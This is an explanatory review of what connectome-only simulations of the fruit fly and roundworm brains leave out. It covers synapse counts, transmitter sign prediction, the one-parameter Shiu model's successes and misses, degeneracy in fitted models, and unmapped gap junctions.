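# What connectome-only brain models leave out

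## What a connectome records and what a model built on it computes

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. A synapse is a contact where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Synapses are so small that biologists mostly need an electron microscope to map them. The first complete connectome, of a roundworm, appeared in 1986, and a connectome of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly followed in 2024. Researchers can use a connectome to simulate the brain it came from. They give every neuron a rule for when it fires, switch on some neurons, for example the sugar-sensing ones, and compute which others respond.

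Simulations built this way leave out much of what a living brain contains. Real neurons also pass current to each other through direct channels, release slow-acting chemicals that drift well beyond any synapse, and differ from one another in their electrical behaviour. A map of synapses shows little of this. For some purposes the loss is small, and a simulation can still predict fairly well whether a fly will extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with, towards sugar water. Predicting that behaviour doesn't establish whether anything in the simulation could amount to hunger or pain.

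Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, fear or pleasure. These experiences are called affect. No instrument detects sentience in an insect, so researchers rely on markers, which are observable traits they take as evidence of sentience, such as an animal's care for an injured limb. The question of transfer is whether such evidence from an animal supports the same conclusion about a model of its brain. This is hard to answer because a model may copy the wiring and still lack whatever the animal's affect depends on.

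### From slices to a wiring diagram

To make a connectome, researchers preserve and stain a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice in an electron microscope. The images are detailed enough to show the synaptic cleft, the gap of 10 to 20 nanometres between two neurons at a synapse, and the vesicles, about 40 nanometres across, in which the sending neuron stores its transmitter. Software aligns the images into one three-dimensional block. Artificial neural networks then trace which parts of the block belong to the same cell and mark likely synapses. People have to proofread the result, because a single error can merge two neurons into one. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that this proofreading took about 33 person-years for the fly.

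A connectome is in effect a long table that gives, for each pair of neurons, the number of synapses from one to the other. Dorkenwald's team treats all the synapses from neuron A to neuron B as a single connection. Typical connections have fewer than ten synapses. To screen out false detections, the team counts only connections with five or more synapses, which leaves about 2.7 million. Of these, 15,837 have more than 100 synapses.

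The connectome undercounts synapses. The software found about 130 million, but the team could attach only 44.7 percent of the receiving ends to a proofread neuron, compared with 93.7 percent of the sending ends. Most of the unattached ends are on thin twigs that the reconstruction failed to join to their neurons. Nearly all large connections are still detected, but small ones may be missing, and the losses vary by brain region. This matters for any model that infers a connection's strength from its synapse count.

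### The maps so far

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, and Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, credits them with the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal. Later teams have revised the map more than once. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a version with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, which are channels that pass current directly between neurons. According to *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks*, the number of connections rises from 2,990 to 6,334 in a newer version. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, still lists the functions of many of the worm's neurons as unknown, almost four decades after the first map was published.

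The fly map of Dorkenwald and colleagues covers 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses from the brain of one adult female. It leaves out the fly's gap junctions because the images are too coarse to show them, so the worm's map is more complete in this respect. The fly map also stops at the neck, so it excludes the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. Until recently, the maps of brain and cord came from different animals.

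*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in 2026, maps the connected brain and nerve cord of a single adult female fly. The team cut 7,010 sections and expected to find about 160,000 neurons, and 155 proofreaders spent three and a half years correcting the automatic tracing. The map lacks two small visual structures, the lamina and the ocellar ganglion. It also lacks many connections, because only 18 percent of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides. However, relative synapse counts agree closely with older maps where the same cell types appear, which suggests that the gaps reduce the number of recorded connections without badly distorting the map. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system.

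### A model with one free number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the fly brain map into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They used an earlier release of the map, which had 127,400 proofread neurons. Most of the neurons missing from that release were photoreceptors, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

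Every neuron in the simulation is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, about the simplest kind of model neuron that still produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. It has one voltage. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and without input the voltage leaks back to a resting value. When it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and the voltage drops back to rest. For neuron $i$ the equations are

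$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

where $v_i$ is the voltage and $g_i$ is the input the neuron is receiving at that moment, in millivolts. When a neuron $j$ with synapses onto $i$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by an amount $w_{ji}$ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The voltage then moves towards $V_{\text{rest}}+g_i$ while $g_i$ itself dies away.

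A neuron's resting voltage is −52 mV and its threshold is −45 mV, so the voltage has to rise 7 mV for the neuron to fire. After a spike, the neuron can't fire again for 2.2 ms. The synaptic decay time $\tau$ is 5 ms. The membrane time $T$, which sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, is the membrane's resistance times its capacitance, or 20 ms. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) gives the same value for its copy of the model on Intel's brain-inspired chips. Shiu and colleagues took these constants from earlier recordings and models, mostly of flies, and gave the same ones to every neuron.

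The map enters through $w_{ji}$, the weight of a connection:

$$w_{ji}=(\pm 1)\times(\text{number of synapses from } j \text{ to } i)\times 0.275\ \text{mV}$$

The sign represents whether neuron $j$ excites or inhibits its targets. Electron microscope images do not show this directly. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the transmitter from small image cubes around synapses (*Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*). It was right for 87 percent of single synapses and for 94 percent of neurons when it took a majority vote over each neuron's synapses. Shiu and colleagues count acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory, and they label a neuron inhibitory if more than half of its output sites are predicted to release GABA or glutamate.

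The remaining neurons, about 7 percent, are predicted to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. These monoamines mostly adjust how other neurons respond over longer periods, but the model treats them as excitatory and has them act on the same millisecond timescale as the other transmitters. The transmitter predictions are also least accurate for these neurons. For cell types that other methods had shown to use serotonin, Eckstein's network predicted the right transmitter in only 33 percent of cases.

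The value of 0.275 mV per synapse is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it by hand so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made one feeding motor neuron, MN9, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The weights don't change during a run, so the simulated fly cannot learn.

### What 0.275 millivolts buys

Take a neuron at rest, and let one other neuron with $N$ synapses onto it fire once. The input $g$ jumps to $0.275N$ mV and decays with a time constant of 5 ms. Solving the equations for the rise $u$ above rest, with $t$ in milliseconds from the jump, gives

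$$u(t)=\frac{0.275N}{3}\left(e^{-t/20}-e^{-t/5}\right)$$

The rise peaks after about 9.2 ms, at $4^{-4/3}\approx 0.157$ of the original jump. The synapse's input fades before the slower membrane can fully respond, so most of the jump never reaches the voltage. Each synapse therefore contributes at most $0.157\times 0.275\approx 0.043$ mV, and covering the 7 mV to threshold takes about 162 synapses. Halving the free parameter would raise this number to about 323.

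Very few connections in the fly brain are that large. A typical connection of, say, ten synapses raises the voltage by 0.43 mV, so 17 of them would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make the target fire. If a single input neuron with $N$ synapses onto the target fires steadily at 100 spikes per second, the average rise is $0.1375N$ mV, and about 51 synapses are enough. So the model mostly computes which neurons receive enough synapses from enough active neurons, after subtracting the inhibitory synapses.

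The subtraction has a catch. No neuron in the model fires unless something drives it, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing.

### How the predictions held up

Scheffer and Meinertzhagen (2021), in *A connectome is not enough*, adopt an engineer's standard that understanding a system means being able to predict what happens when a part of it is switched on or off. Shiu and colleagues tested their model this way, mainly on the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis to sugar. They chose this circuit partly because its sensory and motor neurons both lie inside the imaged volume. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, so its firing in the simulation corresponds to a movement that can be seen in the fly.

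When the sugar neurons were driven at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the team randomly shuffled the connection weights, keeping their overall distribution, MN9 fired in 1 simulation out of 100, so its response depends on the particular wiring. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded and eight activated MN9. A fly needs five of them to extend its proboscis to sugar, and silencing each of the five in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20 percent in three cases.

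The largest test was a screen of 106 cell types. The team activated each type in turn with optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95 percent of the types. That is a good result, but less impressive than the percentage suggests, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, and predicting no movement for every type would have been right 87 percent of the time.

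Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 percent agreed with experiment. Without the optogenetic screen, 84 percent did. The lower figure is a better guide to what the wiring contributes, because most of the screen consists of easy negatives.

Some individual successes are more persuasive than either percentage. One class of taste neuron, named Ir94e after a receptor it carries, was thought to mediate attraction to low salt. In the simulation it suppressed MN9, but not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal, whereas bitter-sensing neurons cancelled it completely. The team then activated both classes in live flies and found the same difference, which nobody had tuned the model to produce.

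A second circuit, for grooming the antennae, gave a similar result. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons synapse directly onto a neuron called aBN1, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78. In the simulation, only JO-CE activated aBN1 robustly, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups should. Calcium imaging in flies showed the same difference. A possible explanation from the model, still untested in flies, is that JO-F neurons also contact three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1.

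These results depend less on the one free parameter than the arithmetic above might suggest. The model was 85 percent accurate with the parameter lowered by 30 percent and 88 percent accurate with it raised by 30 percent. But Shiu and colleagues adjusted the sensory drive to compensate, and most of the predictions only concern whether a neuron fires or whether its rate goes up or down. They do not trust the model's absolute firing rates. The results were more sensitive to the choice of sign. When they made glutamate excitatory, bitter taste no longer inhibited feeding, and the false positive rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent.

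The strongest sugar stimulus activates 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons, under half a percent, and the rest never fire during the simulated second. These experiments test short paths from a sense organ to a muscle or a descending neuron. They provide little evidence about how the brain behaves as a whole, even though the model includes all of it and the company Eon Systems has since connected a model of this kind to a simulated body.

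### Where it failed, and what was missing

Shiu and colleagues trace the misses in the screen to Phantom and Tentacular, two cell types that the model treats as inhibitory, and to Usnea, a cell type that probably works by neuromodulation.

Activating Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, which is odd for an inhibitory neuron. The team guesses that Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, and so stops Scapula from suppressing a third neuron, Roundup, which drives MN9. This requires Scapula to be firing already, as it would be in a living brain. In the model Scapula is silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

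The model fails in a different way on Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding but that is neither necessary nor sufficient for it in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, short protein chains that neurons release as signals, mostly outside synapses. In Usnea alone, they reduced the activity of a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides. The flies behaved as if Usnea were switched off, even though all the synapses on the map were still there. The evidence is indirect and covers only one cell type, but this is a very clear case of a neuron whose function can't be inferred from its wiring.

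Shiu and colleagues are frank about the rest. By their own account the model

- treats every neuron as an identical spiking unit, although some fly neurons do not spike, and ignores its shape;
- makes each neuron purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, and ignores how different receptors respond to the same transmitter;
- has no gap junctions, no neuropeptides and no neuromodulation;
- has no internal state, a lasting condition such as hunger that changes how an animal responds to the same input;
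- starts from a brain in which nothing fires spontaneously;
- inherits whatever mistakes the synapse and transmitter predictions contain.

They expect the model to do badly in circuits with a lot of ongoing inhibition, neuromodulation or extrasynaptic signalling (communication by molecules that diffuse to receptors outside the synapse that released them). The 84 percent score comes from circuits that suit the model, so it isn't a reliable estimate for the fly brain in general.

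Three years earlier, before the whole-brain map was finished, Scheffer and Meinertzhagen had drawn up a longer list of at least 15 areas in which a connectome needs supplementing. They pointed out that an electron microscope map does not show the sign, strength or time constant of its connections, where the receptors are, or how synapses change with learning. They also listed neuromodulators and hormones, gap junctions, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), daily rhythms, the electric fields between cells, differences between individual flies, and the mechanics of the body the brain has to move. One entry, full maps of both sexes with the nerve cord attached, has since been largely completed. They rated understanding of neuromodulators and hormones as low and saw no systematic effort to improve it. They named the interactions among these chemicals as one of the two problems most likely to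 hold the field back. The other was combining so many kinds of data in a single model.

Another way to handle unknown values is to fit them. The model of Shiu and colleagues is connectome-only, because its connections come from the map alone, one simple rule covers all neurons, and the only value adjusted to match activity was the 0.275 mV, which was set by hand. A connectome-constrained model keeps the mapped connections, but training sets the unknown values so that the network performs a task or reproduces recordings. One such network that Shiu and colleagues cite for comparison has 734 free parameters. When a fitted model matches the fly, the match is partly due to the fitting, and further tests are needed to tell how much the wiring contributed.

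## Synaptic strength and sign

Shiu and colleagues set the weights in their model by assuming that all synapses have the same strength and that the sending neuron's transmitter determines a synapse's sign. Neither assumption comes from the connectome, and each fails for some connections.

### From a count to a voltage

A spike that reaches a synapse does not always release transmitter. When it does, the transmitter crosses the cleft and binds to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving neuron that open channels or set off slower changes inside the cell. The average voltage change from one spike is roughly a product of three numbers:

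$$\text{average response}=n\times p\times q$$

Here $n$ is the number of release sites, $p$ is the probability that a site releases transmitter when a spike arrives, and $q$ is the voltage change from a single release, called the quantal size. A synapse count is an estimate of $n$. The probability $p$ differs between synapses and changes with recent use, because a synapse that has just fired several times may have few vesicles ready. The quantal size depends on the number of receptors on the receiving side. It also depends on the synapse's location, because a voltage change shrinks as it spreads along a thin branch. Modulators such as dopamine can alter both $p$ and $q$.

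Contact counts can be misleading about synaptic strength. In recordings reported in *Fast Recruitment of Recurrent Inhibition in the Cat Visual Cortex*, excitatory neurons made on average three contacts onto other excitatory neurons and two onto inhibitory ones. Release probabilities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.83, but the quantal size was much larger at the contacts onto inhibitory neurons. A model that based strength on contact counts would make the connections onto inhibitory neurons weaker, and could easily be wrong.

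Results from rat cortex are more discouraging. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* cites recordings by Markram and colleagues from pairs of neurons, in which the response to a spike varied 20-fold from pair to pair. The size of the response correlated only weakly with the number of synapses and with their position on the cell. Markram's team concluded from simulations that most of the variation came from differences in release probability.

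Synapse size may be a better guide to strength than synapse number. Holler-Rickauer, Köstinger and colleagues (*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*) recorded from connected pairs of excitatory neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the synapses between them with an electron microscope, and found that strength rose linearly with size. Fly researchers mostly use synapse counts, but Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022, *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*) found that in fly larvae the count accurately predicts the total contact area between two neurons, for several transmitters.

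These two results do not establish that count predicts strength through area. The link between area and strength comes from one kind of connection in the mouse, and Barnes and colleagues measured area without recording any voltages.

One connection in the fly allows a more direct check. Each smell receptor neuron makes about 23 synapses onto each projection neuron it contacts, according to *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit*. Electrical recordings had suggested a similar number of release sites, so the count is a good estimate of $n$ here. A single spike in the receptor neuron raises the projection neuron's voltage by about 5 mV. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, each synapse contributes at most 0.043 mV, so 23 synapses would raise it by at most about 1 mV. The comparison is rough because it applies a count from one reconstruction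 to a model built on another, but it suggests that a strength tuned on the feeding circuit is about five times too low for this part of the smell system.

Researchers also disagree about which count to use. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) describe two options, the absolute number of synapses and the number relative to a neuron's total. Suppose neuron A makes ten synapses onto a neuron that receives 200 in total, and ten onto another that receives 2,000. The two connections are equal by absolute number, but the first is ten times as strong by share of input (5 percent against 0.5 percent).

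*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* cites a study of fly larvae in which the number of synapses in a given connection changed drastically as the animal grew, while the connection's share of its target's input stayed fairly constant. If the larva's circuits do the same job throughout, this share probably matters more than the absolute number of synapses. The model of Shiu and colleagues uses the absolute number.

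The recent use of synapses also affects activity across the whole brain. In *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated 20,089 fly neurons, with connections inferred from light-microscope images of single cells. They easily stabilised the network's resting activity by adding short-term depression, the weakening of a synapse during heavy use, but a version with shuffled connections and the same depression fired as if in a seizure. The model of Shiu and colleagues avoids this problem because it is silent at rest, but a model with realistic background activity would need some way to keep that activity stable.

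### The same transmitter can excite or inhibit

Whether a transmitter excites or inhibits a neuron depends on the receptor it binds to, and a neuron's partners may carry different receptors. The worm's smell neuron AWC, for example, releases glutamate onto two neurons, AIY and AIB. It inhibits AIY, where glutamate opens a chloride channel, and excites AIB, where glutamate opens a channel for positive ions. A wiring diagram shows both chemical connections but not that their effects are opposite.

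In the fly, acetylcholine generally excites and GABA inhibits, so the main difficulty is glutamate. Most reported examples in the central brain are inhibitory, but Eckstein and colleagues point to several excitatory ones, and glutamate also excites the fly's muscles. Using single-cell gene-activity data, they calculated that about 80 percent of neurons in the central brain make RNA for both the inhibitory glutamate channel and at least one excitatory glutamate receptor. Because RNA does not show which receptor sits at which synapse, knowing the receptors a cell can make wouldn't settle the sign of its glutamate inputs for most neurons.

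Eckstein and colleagues describe a circuit in which the effect of glutamate, excitatory or inhibitory, should change how a fly turns. The neuron MBON26 makes the fly turn, probably to steer away from unpleasant smells. It connects to DNa03, a neuron that controls turning, both directly and through a neuron that they predict releases glutamate. They reason that when MBON26 is active on one side of the brain, the fly should turn towards that side if glutamate only inhibits, and away from it if glutamate only excites. If glutamate excites DNa03 but inhibits MBON26, the fly should turn away more strongly.

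The wiring is identical in all three cases. Eckstein's team suspects that the mixed case is correct but has not tested this in flies. If confirmed, it would rule out any model that gives each neuron a single sign.

### Predicting the transmitter

In vertebrates, a trained person can often tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses in an electron microscope image, but nobody can do this reliably in insects. Eckstein and colleagues therefore examined which features their neural network used to tell synapses apart, and found small differences in the images. For instance, acetylcholine synapses have a brighter cleft than GABA or glutamate synapses, and glutamate vesicles are slightly larger than GABA vesicles. These features explain only part of the network's success, because a simple classifier given three of them did much worse.

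The 94 percent accuracy for neurons comes from a test on cells excluded from the network's training data. Eckstein's team also checked the network's predictions against 624 cell types whose transmitter other methods had identified, and 91 percent were correct. Accuracy was 96 percent for GABA and 91 percent for both acetylcholine and glutamate. On a second fly brain with different staining and coarser images, the network correctly classified 78 percent of individual synapses and 91 percent of neurons.

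The network's weaknesses come from its labelled data. Biologists know the transmitter of only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the central brain. The labelled set included 587 acetylcholine neurons but only 5 serotonin neurons and 6 octopamine neurons. Some of those serotonin neurons also release neuropeptides, which may be why the network labels about 20 large neuropeptide-releasing neurons as serotonin neurons.

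Some errors are systematic. Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the insect's memory centre, release acetylcholine, but the network labels them as dopamine neurons in both brains. Its predictions agree for 95 percent of the 2,626 cell types matched between the two brains, which is reassuring about image quality but does not rule out repeated errors like this one. The error would not change the sign in the model of Shiu and colleagues, because they treat both transmitters as excitatory. It would change how the memory centre works in a model that gave dopamine its slower, modulatory role.

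A neuron's developmental origin provides a partial check on its predicted transmitter. Fly neurons arise in groups of around 100 called hemilineages, and Eckstein and colleagues found that 88 percent of these groups appear to use a single fast transmitter. A prediction that differs from the rest of the hemilineage is therefore suspect. In one set of six matching leg-control neurons, the network labelled three as releasing glutamate, but it labelled most of their hemilineage as releasing acetylcholine, so all six probably release acetylcholine. Such corrections help identify the transmitter but don't resolve the receptor question.

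The method also assumes that each neuron uses one transmitter. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* examined gene activity in 7,102 neurons from larval flies and found markers for both GABA and glutamate in 612 of them, and for both GABA and acetylcholine in 361. The first group doesn't cause errors in a model that treats both GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. The second group, about 5 percent of the neurons, could be a problem because these cells might excite some partners and inhibit others. Gene markers don't prove that a neuron releases both transmitters, so 5 percent is better read as a rough upper limit for this sample.

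Despite these gaps, the image-based predictions are a big improvement. Huang and colleagues had to infer each neuron's transmitter from the genetic line used to label it. This method classified about 40 percent of their neurons as releasing GABA and 17 percent as releasing acetylcholine. RNA studies cited by Eckstein's team suggest that 10 to 15 percent of neurons in the central brain release GABA and about 45 percent release acetylcholine, so Huang's model probably had far too many inhibitory neurons. Eckstein's team checked the same image collection and considers the collection's labels of limited use for assigning transmitters.

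### Sixty synapses against forty

A small example shows how much can depend on strength and sign. Suppose that neuron A makes 60 synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B makes 40. A is excitatory, and both fire once at the same moment. If we count each of A's synapses as one unit, the net drive on C is

$$D=60+40\,s\,k$$

where $s$ is +1 if B excites C and −1 if B inhibits it, and $k$ is the strength of one of B's synapses compared with one of A's.

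| B's effect on C | Strength of B's synapses | Net drive on C |
|---|---|---|
| Excites | Same as A's | +100 |
| Inhibits | Same as A's | +20 |
| Inhibits | Three times A's | −60 |

All three rows fit the same map. If B is inhibitory, the drive on C turns negative when $k$ exceeds 1.5. That is a small difference compared with the rat recordings, where responses varied 20-fold with little relation to synapse number.

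The example also suggests why some predictions hold even when the synaptic weights are inaccurate. If A made 600 synapses and B made 40 inhibitory ones, B's would have to be more than 15 times as strong as A's to reverse the result. Connectome-only models should work best where one pathway dominates, and worst where excitation and inhibition are nearly balanced.

### Many settings, one behaviour

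Fitting the missing values to an animal's behaviour may not identify them uniquely, because different values can produce the same behaviour, a property called degeneracy. In the classic demonstration, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Many quite different combinations of synaptic strengths and neuron properties produced the same rhythm. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even when they include the best available data on connections.

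The fly's visual system provides a detailed test of what fitting can recover. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types from the pathways that detect motion. They kept the mapped connections and took their signs from data on transmitters and receptors. This left 734 free parameters: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each type-to-type connection. The strengths account for about 600 of these. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million values.

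The team set these values by showing the model short film sequences and adjusting it until a second, simpler network could read from the model's activity how things in the film were moving. The second network saw only the activity at a single instant, so it could not detect motion on its own. The training used no recordings of neural activity. The team repeated it to get 50 models with the same wiring.

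Together, the ten fitted models that performed best on the task correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more strongly to light or to dark for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the answer. The single best model was correct for 30 of the 32. The ten also correctly predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones.

But the 50 models differed in how they predicted T4c, a subtype of T4 that responds to upward motion in a real fly, would behave. In one group of models it responded to upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The group that matched the fly performed best, but its error was less than half a percent lower than that of the group with the downward preference. Good performance on the motion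 task was therefore only weak evidence that a particular neuron in the model worked as it does in the fly.

The upward and downward groups used different mechanisms. Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that inhibit T4, swapped their preferences for light and dark between the groups. Selecting models by a single measurement can therefore also correct their predictions for other cell types. When the team kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 also had the correct preferences, even though the team hadn't used recordings from those two types to choose the models.

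Lappalainen and colleagues also removed information from the model to see which measurements mattered. When they kept the full connectome but gave the free parameters random values, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark, but predicted motion responses poorly. When they fitted the parameters but withheld the synapse signs, predictions of light and dark preference became unreliable. When they withheld the synapse counts but kept the list of connected neurons, the model could predict which neurons respond selectively to motion, but not which direction those neurons prefer.

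So signs and connections are enough for some properties, while others also need the strengths. A model that sorted all the cell types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), with shared values within each group, did about as poorly as one with random values, and using a single strength for the whole brain is even coarser.

Other results also suggest caution about how far this success extends. In tests on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, the team found that wiring alone was far more informative when connections were sparse. With 10 percent of possible connections present, the correlation between predicted and true activity was typically 0.85, and with 80 percent present it fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Brains are sparsely connected, which helps, but better measurements of connection strength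 would help too. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* compared predictions with recordings from 91 cell types in the fly's visual system. The predictions were accurate for the orientation a neuron prefers but surprisingly poor for how much of the visual field it responds to.

One can choose among the possible settings by training the model on a task or by fitting it to recordings. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) ask how many neurons one would have to record for the fitting. They simulate two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher stands in for the real brain. The student has the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers adjust the student to match the activity of a few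 of the teacher's neurons, then check how well it predicts the activity of the rest.

The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance after matching only a small number of recorded ones. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it takes to describe the whole network's activity, rather than on the number of neurons in the network. The same procedure failed without the connectome. Two of the teachers used fly wiring, one from the larva's movement circuits and one from the circuits for the adult's sense of direction.

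These results are encouraging because a large brain with simple activity might need few recordings. But they come from a best case, in which the student starts with the teacher's true connectivity and the teacher is a simulation with no modulators or other unmapped signals. A student model of a real fly would start with synapse counts and predicted signs, some of them wrong. The activity of a whole brain, across everything an animal does, may also have many more dimensions than the activity of a circuit that tracks direction.

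A connectome is therefore compatible with many possible brains that share the same wiring but differ in synaptic strengths and signs. Shiu and colleagues choose one of these by assumption. Lappalainen and colleagues narrow them down to those that can detect motion, but still end up with models in which the same neuron does different things. Their approach works as well as it does because researchers agree on what the motion pathways are for, and because 26 earlier studies had recorded from the same cells. It is much less clear what task one would train a model on to find the strengths and signs behind hunger or pain.

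## Gap junctions

Fitting a model can correct the strength and sign of connections already on the map. Fly brain maps don't include gap junctions, so a model built from one has no gap junction strengths for fitting to correct.

### How current passes between two neurons

In invertebrates, gap junctions consist of proteins called innexins. Eight innexins form a half-channel in the membrane of one neuron. When it meets a half-channel in a neighbouring neuron, the two make a pore that connects the insides of the cells. Ions then flow from the cell with the higher voltage to the cell with the lower one. To a first approximation, the current is

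$$I=g(V_1-V_2)$$

where $g$ is the conductance of the junction, a measure of how easily current passes. Suppose $g$ is 1 nanosiemens (nS), neuron 1 is at −40 mV and neuron 2 is at −60 mV. The difference is 20 mV, so a current of 20 picoamperes (pA) flows into neuron 2, raising its voltage and lowering neuron 1's. If the two voltages swap, the same 20 pA flows the other way.

The faster neuron 2 leaks charge, the less its voltage rises. Suppose its resting voltage is −60 mV, its leak conductance is 4 nS, and neuron 1 is held at −40 mV. Neuron 2 settles at the voltage where the current entering through the gap junction equals the current leaking out. If $x$ is its rise above rest in mV, then $1\times(20-x)=4x$, so it rises by 4 mV. In general, the fraction of neuron 1's voltage change that reaches neuron 2 is $g/(g+g_{\text{leak}})$.

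At a chemical synapse, by contrast, the transmitter briefly opens channels in the receiving neuron. The resulting current is roughly $g_s(t)(E-V_2)$, where $g_s(t)$ is the conductance of the open channels and $E$ is a voltage that depends on the type of receptor. While the channels are open, the current moves the receiving neuron's voltage $V_2$ towards $E$, whatever the sending neuron's voltage is by then. Signals cross in one direction only, and in the model of Shiu and colleagues they cross only when the sending neuron fires.

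A gap junction has almost no delay because it releases no transmitter. It also passes voltage changes too small to make either neuron fire. It has no fixed sign, because current flows into a neuron from a neighbour at a higher voltage and out to one at a lower voltage. The single +1 or −1 that Shiu and colleagues give each neuron can't represent a sign that changes with voltage.

Some gap junctions pass current more easily in one direction than the other, which is called rectification. If the junction above had a conductance of 1 nS one way and 0.1 nS the other, swapping the voltages would reverse the current and reduce it from 20 pA to 2 pA. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, the first study of electrical coupling, by Furshpan and Potter in crayfish, was of a rectifying junction. Work on the fly suggests that rectification arises when the two neurons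 contribute different innexin variants. A realistic simulation would therefore need data on which innexins form each junction, as well as where the junction is.

### What the maps contain

Worm connectomes include gap junctions, and the updated map that Emmons analysed in 2024 also includes those between muscle cells. A model's gap junctions depend partly on which version of the map it uses. However, finding a junction in an image does not reveal its conductance.

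Much less is known about the fly's gap junctions. *Anatomical distribution and functional roles of electrical synapses in Drosophila* (Ammer, Vieira and colleagues, 2022) gives their size as around 10 to 20 nanometres, too small for the electron microscopy used for large maps to resolve.

Ammer's team instead labelled innexins with antibodies and looked for them under a light microscope. They tested all eight types of fly innexin and found six in the nervous system. Three appeared only in glia, and two only in small areas. The sixth, shakB, was widespread in neurons of the visual system, the central brain and the nerve cord. It was more abundant in areas that process sensory signals than in higher centres such as the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre.

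The shakB signal was, if anything, weakly anticorrelated with the density of chemical synapses, so a modeller can't estimate the number of gap junctions in a region from its synapse count.

This antibody map probably misses some junctions. Ammer and colleagues saw no clear innexin signal in the mushroom body, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Gap junction networks in mushroom bodies participate in visual learning and memory*, had found gap junctions there by tracing dye as it passed between cells. The antibodies did not detect innexin 7 at all, but *The innexin 7 gap junction protein contributes to synchronized activity* reports a role for it in the antennal lobe, the fly's first relay for smell. The antibodies showed innexin 2 only in glia, but *A new player in circadian networks* reports that reducing innexin 2 in clock neurons lengthened the fly's daily rhythm. Ammer and colleagues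 acknowledge that their method could miss weak expression. It also can't show which two cells a junction connects.

Researchers can find a neuron's electrical partners by injecting it with a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions and seeing where the dye spreads. Ammer's team did this with VS and HS cells, large visual neurons that respond to the image motion a fly sees as it moves. The dye spread to other cells in all ten injections. It reached neighbouring VS or HS cells and neurons that descend towards the body, and from VS cells it also reached dozens of smaller neurons. In mutant flies without working shakB, the dye stayed in the injected cell in all eight injections. So these neurons belong to large electrical networks that are missing from the fly's wiring diagram.

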